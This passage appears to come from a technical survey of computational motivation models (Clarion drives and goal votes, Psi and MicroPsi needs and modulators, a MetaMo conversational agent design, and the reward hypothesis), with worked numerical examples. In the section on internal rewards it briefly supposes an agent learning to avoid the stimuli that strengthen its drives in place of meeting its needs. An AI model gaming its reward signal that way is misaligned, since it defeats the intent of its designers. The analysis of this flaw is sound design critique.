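food = 0.95 × max(0.30 × deficit, stimulus × deficit)

company = 0.50 × deficit × stimulus + 0.20

danger = 0.98 × stimulus × sensitivity

"Company" here means the drive for affiliation and belongingness. The formula for danger uses sensitivity in place of the deficit. The earlier tutorial used certainty there, which is mathematically equivalent but changes what the model explains. Sensitivity explains why the more nervous of two people who smell the same smoke has the stronger drive, while certainty explains why one person's drive grows as the evidence of a fire improves.

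Suppose it is later in the evening in the shared house. The agent still has not eaten, so its energy deficit has risen to 0.8, and its social contact deficit has risen to 0.6. It can smell somebody's cooking (a stimulus of 0.5) and hear its friend laughing in her room (0.9). It also smells faint smoke (0.3), and its sensitivity to danger is 0.5. These inputs are made up, but the constants are the published sample values.

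| Drive | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.95 × max(0.30 × 0.8, 0.5 × 0.8) | 0.38 |
| Company | 0.50 × 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Danger | 0.98 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.147 |

Company comes first even though its deficit is smaller than food's, because the laughter is a strong cue and the drive has a baseline. If the house were silent and nobody were cooking, company would fall to 0.20 and food to 0.228, so the agent would look for a meal. Without the maximum, food would fall to zero, and a very hungry agent would look for company instead.

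With the sample constants, Clarion responds weakly to danger. The smell of smoke counts for less than the baseline for company, which an agent would have even after a whole day with friends. With a sensitivity of 0.5, a room visibly on fire (a stimulus of 1) would give 0.49, barely more than the sound of a friend laughing. Simon's interrupt system avoids this problem by giving danger a much lower threshold than hunger. A modeller could get a similar effect in Clarion by raising the sensitivity to danger.

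Wilson recommends using an explicit drive equation mainly to test a new agent, then replacing it with a trained neural network in the finished agent. This fits Sun's view that drives are implicit, but it makes the drives harder to check, since a network may depart from the equation in situations its training did not cover.

### Two ways of choosing a goal

The metacognitive subsystem can turn drives into a goal in two ways. Under winner-take-all, the agent adopts the goal that best serves its strongest drive. In the example, the drive for company is strongest, at 0.47, so the agent visits its friend. Hunger is nearly as strong but does not affect the choice.

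Wilson and colleagues prefer the other method, a weighted vote in which each drive supports several goals at once:

goal strength = sum over all drives of (relevance × drive strength)

Relevance measures how well a goal serves a drive in the present situation. Suppose the housemates tend to gather in the shared kitchen, so eating there also provides some company. The relevances below, like the inputs, are made up.

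| Goal | Relevance to food | Relevance to company | Relevance to danger | Goal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat in the shared kitchen | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Visit the friend in her room | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Eat alone upstairs | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Look for the source of the smoke | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |

The kitchen gets 0.7 × 0.38 = 0.27 from food and 0.6 × 0.47 = 0.28 from company. It has the highest total, although it is not the best place for either eating or talking. The vote therefore satisfies Tyrrell's requirement of compromise, though Bryson's results leave some doubt about how much compromise helps.

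The vote has a weakness that winner-take-all does not: several weak drives can together outweigh a stronger one. If five social drives each have a strength of 0.3 and a party has a relevance of 0.5 to all of them, the party gets 0.75. Leaving a burning house gets at most 0.49 if the agent's sensitivity to danger is 0.5, so the agent goes to the party. Under winner-take-all, the single drive of 0.49 would beat every drive of 0.3, and the agent would leave the house. Walking always won in Tyrrell's first free-flow hierarchy for the same reason.

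A goal that comes from a request goes through the same vote. When a housemate asks the agent to take the bins out, the request might stimulate the drive for recognition and achievement, for which the sample formula is 0.40 × deficit × stimulus + 0.10. With a deficit of 0.5 and a stimulus of 0.8, the drive's strength is 0.26. Even with a relevance of 0.9, the drive adds only 0.23 to the score for taking the bins out, so the agent leaves them until after dinner.

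The metacognitive subsystem adds a bonus to the current goal to keep the agent from switching goals too often. Suppose the agent is already in its friend's room when the vote happens. Without a bonus, it leaves for the kitchen immediately, because eating scores 0.55 and the visit only 0.42. A bonus of 0.1 raises the visit to 0.52, which is still too low, but a bonus of 0.15 raises it to 0.57, so the agent stays and talks. If nothing else changes, it goes down to eat when its deficit in company has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.41. The bonus works like the persistence bonus in the simpler agents that shuttle between food and water, except that it protects a goal, which may serve several drives, rather than a single drive.

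The choice need not go to the highest total. Clarion can pick a goal at random, with a probability proportional to

e^(goal strength / temperature)

This is a Boltzmann distribution, and its temperature sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.1, without a bonus, the agent chooses the kitchen 70% of the time, the friend 20%, the meal upstairs 9% and the smoke 1%. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities range only from 30% for the kitchen to 20% for the smoke. Some randomness helps a model reproduce the way people vary, but it also means an agent may occasionally ignore an urgent need.

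Lynch describes a variant closer to Simon's thresholds, in which a drive can change the goal only when it rises above its own threshold. If no drive is high enough, the agent may do nothing for a while. In Lynch's illustration, Mockingbird's threshold is 0.8 for tension and 0.3 for relaxation. The drive towards tension grows through a quiet passage. When it passes 0.8, the program adopts the goal of raising the tension and keeps that goal until another drive crosses its threshold. Lynch expected a low threshold for tension to produce more aggressive playing, but was describing a design that had not yet been used in performance.

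The relevances matter at least as much as the formulas, and a full agent needs one for every pairing of a drive with a goal. In their earlier tutorial, Wilson and colleagues suggest calculating them from how well each goal has served each drive in the past. In the software Wilson describes, the modeller enters them by hand. The modeller can also add a second sum for facts that are not drives, such as whether the kitchen is free.

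### A list of goals or a stack

When the agent switches from one goal to another, Clarion has two ways of storing the old one. One is a goal stack, where the agent puts the new goal on top of the old one. Only the top goal is active, and when the agent removes it, the one beneath becomes active again. If the agent smells smoke on its way to the rice, it puts "find the smoke" on top of "eat". When it finds that the smoke is from burnt toast, it removes the top goal and continues towards the rice.

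The stack is good for fixed routines, but Wilson and colleagues consider it too tidy for human motivation. An agent with a stack cannot go back to an older goal for a moment and keep the newer one in reserve. They prefer a goal list, in which every goal is accessible and the goals compete. Each goal has an activation that depends on how often and how recently the agent has set it:

activation = initial value + c × (t₁^−d + t₂^−d + …)

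Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the times since each occasion when the agent set the goal, and c and d are constants. If the initial value is 0, c is 1 and d is 0.5, each occasion adds 1 divided by the square root of the time since then.

| | "Eat", set 100 and 25 steps ago | "Find the smoke", set 4 steps ago |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 96 steps later | 0.07 + 0.09 = 0.16 | 0.10 |

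Another Boltzmann choice picks the active goal. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent now pursues the smoke with a probability of 88%. If it sets neither goal again, the probability that it returns to eating rises to 65% after 96 steps. The newest goal usually comes first and older ones come back later, so the list can behave much like a stack. But there is a 12% risk that the agent would go back to the rice with the smoke still unexplained.

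Drive strength does not appear in the activation formula, so an interrupted goal fades at the same rate whether the agent is slightly hungry or starving. Hunger can keep the "eat" goal active only indirectly, if the metacognitive subsystem sets that goal again and so adds a new term to the sum. In Wilson's example, the action that sets a new goal first clears the existing ones, so an agent built this way would forget its interrupted meal, as the robot with the hormone did.

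### From the goal to an action

The action-centred subsystem receives the current situation and the current goal. Its explicit level might contain a rule such as "if the goal is to eat and the fridge is closed, open the fridge". At its implicit level, a neural network estimates a Q value for each available action. Clarion then combines the two levels, for example by choosing one at random with a probability that depends on how well each has performed so far.

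Because the goal is part of the input, the agent can behave differently in the same kitchen. Opening the fridge might have a value of 0.9 when the goal is to eat and 0.1 when the goal is to find the smoke, even if the agent stands in the same spot and is equally hungry. The drives affect behaviour mainly through the choice of goal, so they do not have to select the action directly as they do in a free-flow hierarchy.

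Goals can direct thinking as well as movement. In one Clarion model of human reasoning, the metacognitive subsystem detects that memory has produced no answer and switches to the goal of inferring one from the lack of a memory. For example, someone who cannot recall ever shaking hands with Richard Nixon may conclude that it never happened, because it would be hard to forget.

Drives also have some effects that don't go through the goal. The metacognitive subsystem can use drives to decide how much effort to put into a problem. It can also shift the balance between rules and intuition along an inverted-U curve as the drives to avoid harm grow stronger.

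### Making the reward inside the agent

Q-learning in Clarion needs a reward that the outside world does not supply, so a module in the metacognitive subsystem produces it. The module takes the agent's perceptions, drives and current goal as input and evaluates how far the new state satisfies the drives and goal. It can be a neural network, a set of explicit rules, or both.

The reward may be binary, with 1 for success and 0 otherwise, or graded. Suppose the agent adopts the goal of eating in the shared kitchen and eats its fill, but everybody has gone to bed. A binary module that looks only at the goal gives 1. A graded module might instead weight each drive by its strength and reward the share of its deficit that has gone. The meal removes all of the food deficit and none of the deficit in company, so this imaginary rule gives

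0.38 / (0.38 + 0.47) = 0.45

If a housemate had been there and the conversation had removed half the deficit in company, the reward would have been 0.72.

The module has to judge whether a drive is satisfied by some measure other than the drive's strength, such as the deficit itself. If the agent puts in earplugs, its drive for company falls from 0.47 to 0.20 because the stimulus drops to zero, but the deficit stays at 0.6. An agent rewarded for any fall in drive strength could learn to avoid the stimuli that strengthen its drives instead of reducing its deficits.

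According to Wilson and colleagues, it needs to evaluate only the states that directly satisfy a goal, because Q-learning passes value back to earlier steps.

Descriptions of Clarion differ on what the reward should measure. In the earlier tutorial, the module checks whether the agent has satisfied its goal, in the context of its drives. By 2012 it could evaluate the goal, the drives or both. Sun (2025), in *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, bases the reward on the overall satisfaction of the drives. The choice affects what the agent learns when it reaches a goal but the result is bad. If the agent visits its friend and they quarrel, a reward for reaching the goal strengthens the actions that led to the visit, while a reward based on drives does not.

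Ideally, the agent would also learn which goals to set. In the 2012 software, the metacognitive modules could in principle learn rules, but Wilson notes that they received no feedback to learn from. An agent could therefore get better at reaching the kitchen without learning, in the same way, that the kitchen was a poor choice of goal. In Sun's 2025 account, reinforcement learning occurs in both the metacognitive and the action-centred subsystems.

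### Language models as the implicit level

Sun gave language models a place in Clarion in 2024, arguing that they correspond roughly to human intuition and instinct, which they pick up from vast amounts of text, but that they lack intrinsic motives. In Sun's view, reinforcement learning from outside feedback does not make up for this lack, because it does not explain where the feedback would come from in the natural world. Clarion's motivational and metacognitive subsystems would supply the feedback from drives such as achievement, affiliation, power, autonomy and deference.

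Sun expects this to make language models more autonomous and consistent, easier for people to understand, and better aligned with human values. The claim about understanding is fairly persuasive, since people are used to predicting others whose motives resemble their own. The claim about values is weaker, because human drives include power and autonomy, and people who have all of these drives often act against one another's interests. Much would depend on the gains and baselines the designer chose.

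The 2025 paper puts language models at the lower level of the subsystems, where Clarion previously had small neural networks. Sun illustrates the design with an imagined episode in which somebody asks an agent, in a house it does not know, to bring a knife:

1. The explicit level of the action-centred subsystem searches its knowledge and finds nothing useful. It prompts the language model below, which suggests thinking the problem over.
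2. The request passes to the non-action-centred subsystem. Its explicit level also finds nothing, but its language model suggests trying the kitchen.
3. The agent goes to the kitchen, narrows the search in the same way, finds a knife and delivers it.
4. The metacognitive subsystem works out a reward from the satisfaction of the active drives, such as achievement.
5. That reward trains the language model that helps to choose actions, and the agent extracts explicit rules from what the model has learned.

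If the attempt goes badly, a language model in the metacognitive subsystem analyzes what went wrong and the agent tries again. The reward depends on the agent's own motives as well as the user's judgment. An agent with a weak drive for achievement would learn less from fetching the same knife, and one with a strong drive for affiliation might learn mainly to please whoever asked.

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) describes Clarion as a close precursor of its motivational layer for conversational agents. The layer keeps Clarion's combination of fast motivational signals and slower symbolic goals, and it separates appraising a situation from modulation, the adjustment of how the agent thinks and acts.

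## Needs that also change how the agent thinks: Psi and MicroPsi

Drives in Clarion work mainly through the goals they produce, but in the Psi theory of Dietrich Dörner, a psychologist at the University of Bamberg, they also change how the agent perceives, remembers and plans while it pursues a goal. For example, a very thirsty agent looks around less and plans more crudely as it heads for water. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, later turned the theory into a cognitive architecture called MicroPsi, and other researchers have since adapted it for agents that mostly talk.

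### A steam engine with tanks

Dörner, Schaub and Detje, in *Das Leben von Ψ* (2001, "The Life of Psi"), describe a simulated steam engine on wheels that has to keep itself running on an island. The island has 45 places, which the engine tells apart by features such as trees, puddles and caves. It can move in eight directions, and it can take, sift, suck, hammer or shake what it finds. It gets water from puddles and fuel from oily plants such as sunflowers, and at some places falling rocks damage it. Dörner and his colleagues chose a steam engine to show how general the principles are.

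Psi and MicroPsi model each need as a tank that drains over time and that certain events refill. The deficit is the distance from the water level up to a mark on the tank, and both call the resulting drive an urge. Dörner and colleagues credit the picture to Lorenz, but they use the water to represent what the agent has in store, which acting refills, rather than Lorenz's pent-up drive, which acting drains.

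One version of the urge is the logarithm of the deficit added up over time, so it depends partly on past deficits, a fault it shares with Lorenz's tank. The article also gives a simpler version, in which the urge is proportional to the present deficit.

The engine could just about survive with needs only for water, fuel and freedom from damage. Dörner and colleagues add needs for certain kinds of information to improve its chances.

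One need is certainty. An expectation that comes true adds to this tank and a surprise drains it, whether or not the event is pleasant. Someone who correctly predicts a thunderstorm gains certainty even if they get soaked. Not knowing where to find water, or how to get there, also drains the tank.

Competence is the need to be able to do things. Satisfying any need raises the agent's competence, and leaving one unsatisfied lowers it, so an agent that stays thirsty for a long time also loses confidence. Having any effect on the world raises competence too. A person whose competence is low might paint a picture, eat a slice of cake or throw a teacup at the wall to raise it.

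Affiliation is the need for signs of acceptance, such as a smile. People also learn new signs of this kind, so a punk feels good at the sight of somebody else's mohawk. If an agent can get these signs only by satisfying the needs of others, affiliation makes it behave altruistically. (The steam engine lives alone and has no use for this.)

Psi uses the needs for competence and certainty to explain exploration, which bodily drives had failed to explain. In one run the engine nearly died of thirst before it had learned where the water was. Once it knows its world well, it moves between fuel and water by routine and satisfies each need while the deficit is still small. Satisfying such small deficits adds little to competence, which also declines slowly by itself. As competence falls, the engine eventually leaves its route and tries other places, and what it learns there helps if a source later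 dries up. Hebb's worry about adding a new drive for every observation that existing drives can't explain applies here, but less than usual, because these two needs also determine how cautiously the agent thinks.

### The needs in MicroPsi

The MicroPsi Project presents its architecture as a more abstract and formal version of Psi. Bach (2016), in *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture*, sorts the needs into bodily, social and cognitive ones and holds that every goal serves at least one of them. The needs are hard-wired and the goals are flexible. A 2019 version of the model, which Bach and two colleagues designed for conversational agents, has these twelve:

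| Need | What fills it | What drains it |
|---|---|---|
| Food | eating | time |
| Water | drinking | sweating |
| Health | healing | injury |
| Rest | recovery | exertion |
| Affiliation | acceptance | rejection |
| Legitimacy | virtue | breaking a norm |
| Status | winning | losing |
| Nurturing | compassion | pity |
| Affection | connection | abandonment |
| Competence | success | failure |
| Uncertainty reduction | a confirmed expectation | a disappointed one |
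| Aesthetics | enjoyment | disgust |

Legitimacy here means living up to norms that the agent has internalized. Aesthetics covers both a taste for particular stimuli, such as certain landscapes, and a wish for better-ordered ideas. The list does not include survival, which Bach's *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits* (2012) treats as an abstract concept that the agent serves by eating and avoiding injury, without representing it.

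Most needs also have levels that fall over time without any event. The suggested decay is slow at first, then fast, then slow again. A level that starts full is still at 95% a quarter of the way through the decay, at 50% halfway through, and at 5% three quarters of the way through. An agent with this curve feels almost no hunger for a while after a meal and then gets hungry quite suddenly.

### Choosing a motive and sticking to it

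In Psi, experience turns urges into motives. Dörner and colleagues give the example of a sausage stall on the market square in Coburg: someone who has once eaten there will think of it when hungry again. The motives then compete, and the strongest takes control:

motive strength = urge × expected success

If hunger is 0.6 and the agent estimates a 50% chance of finding food, the motive has a strength of 0.30. If its wish for company is 0.4 and it estimates a 90% chance of success, that motive has a strength of 0.36, so the agent seeks company first.

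The agent looks for a way to reach the winning motive's goal, first by searching its memory for a complete route. If it finds none, it tries to build one by joining remembered steps. If that fails, it resorts to trial and error, preferring actions it has not yet tried in that place. Fruitless planning lowers its competence, which makes it give up the search earlier.

A selection threshold protects the motive in control. In effect, another motive has to exceed it by a margin to take over. With a margin of 0.1, an agent already looking for food would ignore the wish for company in the example above, since 0.36 is less than 0.40. The threshold serves the same purpose as the persistence bonus in simpler agents and Clarion's bonus for the current goal, but in Psi the margin rises and falls with the agent's condition. A high threshold helps the agent finish what it started but can make it miss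 an unexpected opportunity or danger.

### When a weak need has a deadline

Bach adds urgency to the considerations that decide between motives. In the 2019 formulas each need has a level between 0 and 1 and a positive weight:

urge strength = weight × [1 − level]²

urgency = weight × [(window − time left) / window]²

The square brackets limit the value inside them to between 0 and 1 before it is squared. The window is the period over which urgency builds up, so an event further away has zero urgency. Squaring makes small shortfalls count for very little. In the shared house, the agent's energy level of 0.4 gives an urge of 0.36, while its contact level of 0.7 gives an urge of only 0.09. The energy deficit is twice the contact deficit, but the urge it produces is four times as strong.

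Suppose the friend in the kitchen has to leave for a train and the window is 30 minutes. The rice will keep, so hunger has no urgency. The published formulas do not specify how urge and urgency combine to determine the choice. If the agent adds them, with all weights at 1, company overtakes hunger as the departure approaches.

| Minutes until the friend leaves | Urgency of company | Company, total | Hunger, total |
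|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 14 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.36 |

With no selection threshold, the agent stops eating about 14 minutes before the friend leaves. With a threshold of 0.2, it keeps eating until about 9 minutes before.

This result depends on adding urgency to the urge. If urgency multiplied the urge instead, as in urge × (1 + urgency), the score for company could never rise above 0.18, and the agent would miss seeing its friend. But adding also has a fault, because urgency does not depend on the shortfall. With six minutes left, an agent with no need for company would still score 0.64 for seeing its friend, and would leave its dinner to do so.

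The calculation also has to include expected success. One minute before the departure, the urgency is 0.93, but if the friend is two minutes away, the agent has no chance of catching her. Dörner multiplies by expected success, so the motive's strength falls to zero and the agent goes back to its rice.

Urgency also gives more weight to the smell of smoke, which counted for too little in Clarion's sample formulas. A safety level of 0.9 gives an urge of only 0.01, but if the agent judges that a fire could block the stairs in five minutes, the urgency is 0.69 and safety easily outweighs hunger. This has the same effect as Simon's low threshold for danger, provided that the agent can estimate how much time it has.

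### Pleasure, pain and things to come

In MicroPsi, a rise in the level of a need produces pleasure and a fall produces pain. The amount of pleasure depends on the size of the rise, the need's gain factor, and the agent's sensitivity to pleasure. A very low level also causes continuous pain, which in the suggested setting starts when the level drops to 10% and peaks when it reaches zero.

A reward arrives gradually, in proportion to

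t × e^(−t²/2)

which climbs quickly to a peak at t = 1 and has delivered 99.78% of its total by t = 3.5. The model stretches this curve to the length of the event. If the reward from a meal takes 35 minutes to arrive, it is strongest after ten.

Pleasure and pain, multiplied by the weight of the need, drive learning. After pleasure, the agent connects the need with the present situation and treats that situation as a goal, while after pain it treats the situation as something to avoid. The agent also keeps a running record of what it has perceived and done. In Psi, most of this record soon fades, but a change in a need strengthens the part recorded just before it, so the steps that led to water, for example, remain available as a plan. This is close to Hull's idea that reducing a drive reinforces a response, but because the needs include certainty and competence, the agent can learn from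 guessing correctly as well as from eating.

An event can have an effect before it happens. MicroPsi has a list of expected events, each with a certainty c, the agent's skill s at dealing with it, a size and a time. When the agent turns its attention to one of them, it gets some of the pleasure or pain in advance:

anticipated gain = c × s × gain / (1 + discount × time left)

anticipated loss = c × (1 − s) × loss / (1 + discount × time left)

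Suppose the agent has to give a talk that could lower its status by 0.8. The certainty is 0.9, the agent's skill is 0.5 and the discount is 0.1 per hour. Thinking about the talk ten hours ahead brings a penalty of 0.18, which rises to 0.33 an hour ahead. If practice raises the skill to 0.9, the penalty an hour ahead falls to 0.07, so the agent has a reason to practise. It could also avoid the penalty by thinking about something else, since an expected event has this effect only while the agent attends to it.

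MicroPsi makes distant events matter less by dividing their value by a term that grows with time, which is called hyperbolic discounting. The factor γ in reinforcement learning would also make distant events matter less, but a hyperbolic agent can change its preference as the events get closer. Suppose a snack is worth 0.4, a dinner three hours later is worth 0.8, and the discount rate is 1 per hour. Eleven hours before the snack, the discounted values are 0.03 for the snack and 0.05 for the dinner, so the agent prefers the dinner. One hour before the snack, they are 0.20 and 0.16, so it prefers the snack. With γ, the ratio between the two values would stay the same, and so would the preference. People often change their minds in this way, so hyperbolic discounting may suit a model of human motivation, though it makes an agent worse at keeping to its plans.

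### Six modulators

A modulator changes how the agent thinks and acts and leaves its goals alone. The 2019 version of MicroPsi has six.

| Modulator | Computed from | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | pleasure minus pain | how good or bad the situation seems |
| Arousal | strength and urgency of all the urges together | energy, readiness to act, speed of reaction |
| Dominance | competence in general and skill at the current goal | whether the agent approaches or retreats |
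| Resolution level | strength of the current goal's urge, reduced by its urgency | amount of detail in perception and thought |
| Focus | strength and urgency of the current goal, reduced by low competence | selection threshold and breadth of attention |
| Exteroception | uncertainty and low competence, reduced by a strong or urgent motive | how often the agent checks its surroundings |

To combine several urges, MicroPsi does not simply add them. Each further signal contributes only a share of the room left below a limit. With a limit of 1, urges of 0.36 and 0.09 combine to 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.09 = 0.42. Arousal is then

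(combined urge + combined urgency) / limit − 1

For the agent in the shared house, this value is −0.58 when nothing is urgent and 0.06 when the friend will leave in six minutes. The agent is no hungrier or lonelier than before, but it now moves and reacts faster.

An agent with a competence level of 0.64 and a skill of 0.25 at its current task has a general competence of 0.4, the square root of the product of the two. Its dominance is 0.4 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.35, so it tends to back away. With a skill of 0.81, its general competence would be 0.72 and its dominance 0.53, so it would approach.

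Each modulator moves gradually toward its new value, at a speed set by its volatility, and has a baseline to which it returns.

MicroPsi differs from Psi in how it sets the resolution level. In Psi, any strong need raises arousal, and high arousal lowers the resolution. The agent then compares things less exactly, so it may mistake a place for its goal because the two look alike, or expect an action to work because it worked somewhere similar. Its plans become short and too optimistic. In MicroPsi, only urgency lowers the resolution, and a strong urge raises it. Someone can therefore prepare carefully for an important exam a month away, but will be hasty if it is an hour away. This seems the better account, since a strong need is a good reason to think hard when there is plenty of time.

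Dörner also makes changes in certainty overshoot briefly. If certainty is at 0.9 and a surprise lowers it by 0.1, it first drops to 0.7 and then settles at 0.8. The dip raises arousal sharply, and the agent usually stops what it is doing and looks around, so it appears startled to an observer.

Neither model has a separate module for emotions. When the steam engine finds its way to water blocked, its certainty falls because the obstacle is unexpected, and its competence falls because the obstacle is hard to remove. Both changes raise arousal. If the engine still has moderate competence, it attacks the obstacle, rather blindly because its resolution is low. With little competence it flees or watches from a distance, and with a lot it calmly investigates. "Anger" and "fear" are names for such patterns. Bach similarly describes joy and bliss as the same strong reward, with high arousal in joy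 and low arousal in bliss. Dörner and colleagues accept that their engine cannot feel pride or grief, because these require an agent to reflect on itself and its life.

The evidence from the 2019 work is thin. A person labeled events in videos of human actors, such as a success or a rejection, and the program displayed how needs and modulators would respond. The curves looked plausible, but the researchers did not regard that as proof that the model is psychologically correct. The program also did not have to work out what each event meant, which is the hardest part of the task, because a person had already done so.

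### From OpenPsi to agents that talk

OpenPsi adapts this model for OpenCog, a project to build artificial general intelligence. Anna Mikeda and Ben Goertzel build on OpenPsi in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (June 2026). In their account, OpenPsi adjusts the modulators according to how new a situation is, how much it helps the agent's aims, how much effort it needs and how risky it is.

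MetaMo is a mathematical framework that wraps around a model of this kind. It treats the agent's goals and modulators as a single motivational state. In each cycle the agent appraises its situation and makes a decision, and these two steps together update that state. Two "overgoals" influence the whole process. Individuation favours safety and a stable identity, and transcendence favours exploration and growth.

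MetaMo requires F to satisfy a contraction condition:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

Here x and y are two states the agent might be in, and d is the distance between them. If c is 0.8 and ε is 0.05, two states that are 1 apart are at most 0.85 apart after one cycle and 0.73 after two. Over further cycles, this limit approaches 0.05 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.25. A slightly different mood therefore cannot turn the agent into a completely different character, although a difference smaller than 0.25 may still grow toward that size. Satisfying the condition does not mean that the goals are good, since an agent that returned to the same harmful goal after every disturbance would also satisfy it.

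Mikeda and Goertzel apply these ideas to an agent that acts mainly by talking. Its needs are competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity, legitimacy, nurturing and aesthetic coherence. The agent tries to keep each of them within an acceptable band. An agent that maximised nurturing, by contrast, would never leave anyone alone. Each cycle has ten stages:

1. Perceive the state of the conversation.
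2. Estimate the needs and the urges they produce.
3. Set the modulators.
4. Summarise the agent's condition as a feeling, such as concern or curiosity.
5. Appraise the situation.
6. List possible actions, such as clarifying, empathising or staying silent.
7. Score them and choose one.
8. Carry it out.
9. Compare the outcome with what the agent expected, label it with an emotion and learn from it.
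10. Move the motivational state part of the way towards its new value.

The main novelty is the order of stages 3 and 5. The agent's modulators are already set when it interprets a message, so the same blunt question can seem hostile to an anxious agent and brief to a calm one. However, the stages overlap more than their order suggests. In the paper's example, a student arrives in distress and the need for nurturing rises sharply at stage 2. The agent must have recognised the distress by then, and that is a good part of appraising the situation.

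In that example the modulators settle at high arousal and high resolution, and the feeling is concern. A fast evaluation, which counts for more when urgency and arousal are high, favours empathising. A slow one favours empathising and then guiding the student's breathing, which is what the agent does. In a second example, somebody asks an agent working as a research assistant for the literature on memory and sleep. The agent asks a question to narrow the request before searching, because this reduces uncertainty better than a long search in the wrong direction.

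The slow evaluation scores an action for each goal and adds up the results:

score for one goal = weight × geometric mean of the points in favour × (1 − objection) × (1 − next objection) × …

Points in favour of 0.9 and 0.4 have a geometric mean of 0.6, so a strong point cannot fully make up for a weak one. An objection of 1 reduces the score to zero, which Mikeda and Goertzel regard as close to a veto on unsafe or illegitimate actions. But in their formula, an objection of 1 cancels only the score for its own goal. Suppose nurturing and legitimacy each have a weight of 0.5. An action with 0.9 for nurturing and an objection of 1 under legitimacy scores 0.45 overall, while a harmless action with 0.4 for both scores 0.40, so the agent picks the forbidden action. To work as a veto, the objection would have to reduce the whole weighted sum to zero.

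Stage 10 does not guarantee the contraction condition either. An agent that moves 20% of the way to its new state in each cycle changes slowly, but two slightly different agents can still move further apart. If their new states lie twice as far apart as their old ones, in the same direction, the gap between the agents grows by a factor of 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 per cycle. Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not yet connected their scoring rule with MetaMo's guarantee. They also present the design as a synthesis rather than a complete working system, and both examples are imagined, so nobody has yet tested whether an agent built this way would talk any better than a language model with a good prompt.

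### Too many settings?

One objection to these models is that they have enough adjustable parameters to fit almost any behaviour. In the 2019 version of MicroPsi, each need has about ten, including its weight, its decay, and separate gains and losses for real and anticipated events. Twelve needs make about 120, and six modulators with five settings each add another 30. The list of needs is adjustable too, since Dörner and Güss (2013), in *PSI*, count five basic needs instead of twelve.

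Bach answers that the numbers describe real differences between people. He uses the weight, gain, loss and decay of a few social and cognitive needs to reproduce the "Big Five" personality traits. If competence and certainty decay quickly and fall steeply after a failure, the agent is neurotic, meaning that it is often anxious and takes setbacks badly. If they decay quickly but success is very rewarding, the agent is open to new experience. In an extravert, affiliation decays quickly and satisfying the need for it is very rewarding.

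This makes the settings meaningful but doesn't reduce their number. Four settings for each of four needs give sixteen numbers to account for only five traits, so many combinations will usually produce the same personality. The settings used for a trait have also changed. In 2012 an agent high in openness had a high decay for competence and certainty, and in 2019 it had high weights and gains for competence, uncertainty reduction and aesthetics. Such a change would have been harder to make if the settings had been based on measurements of real people. In 2012 Bach was designing problem-solving tasks to relate personality to performance.

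Dörner and colleagues respond more directly to the suspicion that Psi is merely fitted to the behaviour it explains. They call the theory simple because it has one kind of basic element (a model neuron), one memory format and a few processes that work on it. They also find that even fitting is hard, and call the behaviour of their early versions pitiful. But they accept that explanations after the fact always leave room for suspicion and that the best test is to predict what people will do. They propose putting people and Psi agents into the same unfamiliar world to see whether they make the same mistakes and develop the same routines. A stricter version would fix an agent's settings to match one person, then predict what that person does next, so that the theory's many settings could not be adjusted afterwards to fit the result. For example, someone whose competence falls steeply after failure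 should also give up early on a new task.

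## Reward as the only source of motivation

MicroPsi has about 150 settings for its needs and modulators. Many reinforcement learning researchers think a single number, the reward received after each step, can serve the same purpose, because an agent that learns to maximise it in a demanding world will come to behave as if it had drives and goals.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, calls the central idea the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) examines his claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected total of one number that the agent receives.

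A designer can express the goal of putting the bins out before the lorry comes at seven as a reward of 1 if the bins are on the pavement at seven and 0 otherwise. The goal of keeping warm can be expressed as a reward of 1 for every minute at a comfortable temperature. The agent does not have to represent either goal, because a policy that collects the most reward will also do what the designer intended.

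Bowling identifies the requirements goals must meet for a single reward to express them, without accepting or rejecting the hypothesis outright. Whether several drives meet those requirements is disputed.

The hypothesis concerns what an agent wants and leaves open how the agent gets it. In a discussion that AIhub published, Sutton called intelligence "just the computational part of the ability to achieve goals".

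### One reward in a rich world

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in "Reward is enough" (2021), proposing that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) quote this line in their reply, "Scalar reward is not enough".

The argument is that in a difficult world, even a simple aim can require many skills, so an agent that pursues the aim well enough will have to acquire them. One of the paper's examples is a squirrel whose reward might be the length of its life. To last the winter, the squirrel would have to tell good nuts from rotten ones, remember where it buried them and notice when another squirrel is watching. It would need perception, memory and some social intelligence, even though its reward would depend only on how long it lived.

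Silver and his co-authors list seven abilities that could arise from maximising reward, including language, imitation and generalisation. They explain perception partly as a trade-off. Looking around takes time and energy, but a mistake may be worse, so the agent learns when looking is worthwhile. Other agents need no special treatment, since the learner can regard them as part of its environment.

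The same reasoning can cover drives and goals. A squirrel with little fat left will die soon unless it eats, so its estimates of future reward favour food more strongly as the fat runs down, and it behaves as if it were hungry. It learns to keep burying nuts when a leaf rustles if stopping each time loses it too many nuts, and to run from a hawk if it would lose more by ignoring it. An agent would then learn when to switch goals, which Simon controlled with interrupt thresholds and Clarion's builders with a bonus for the current goal.

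Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and language. Their main objection is that animals pursue several conflicting ends, which one number may not be able to represent. The argument for a single reward also shows only that these skills would increase reward, not that an animal could learn them in time. A squirrel rewarded only for living long might have to starve before it learned that it needs fat, when it would be too late to store any. A designer could let it learn this without starving by adding a penalty for being thin, but that comes close to giving the squirrel a need with a set point.

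### Where the reward should come from

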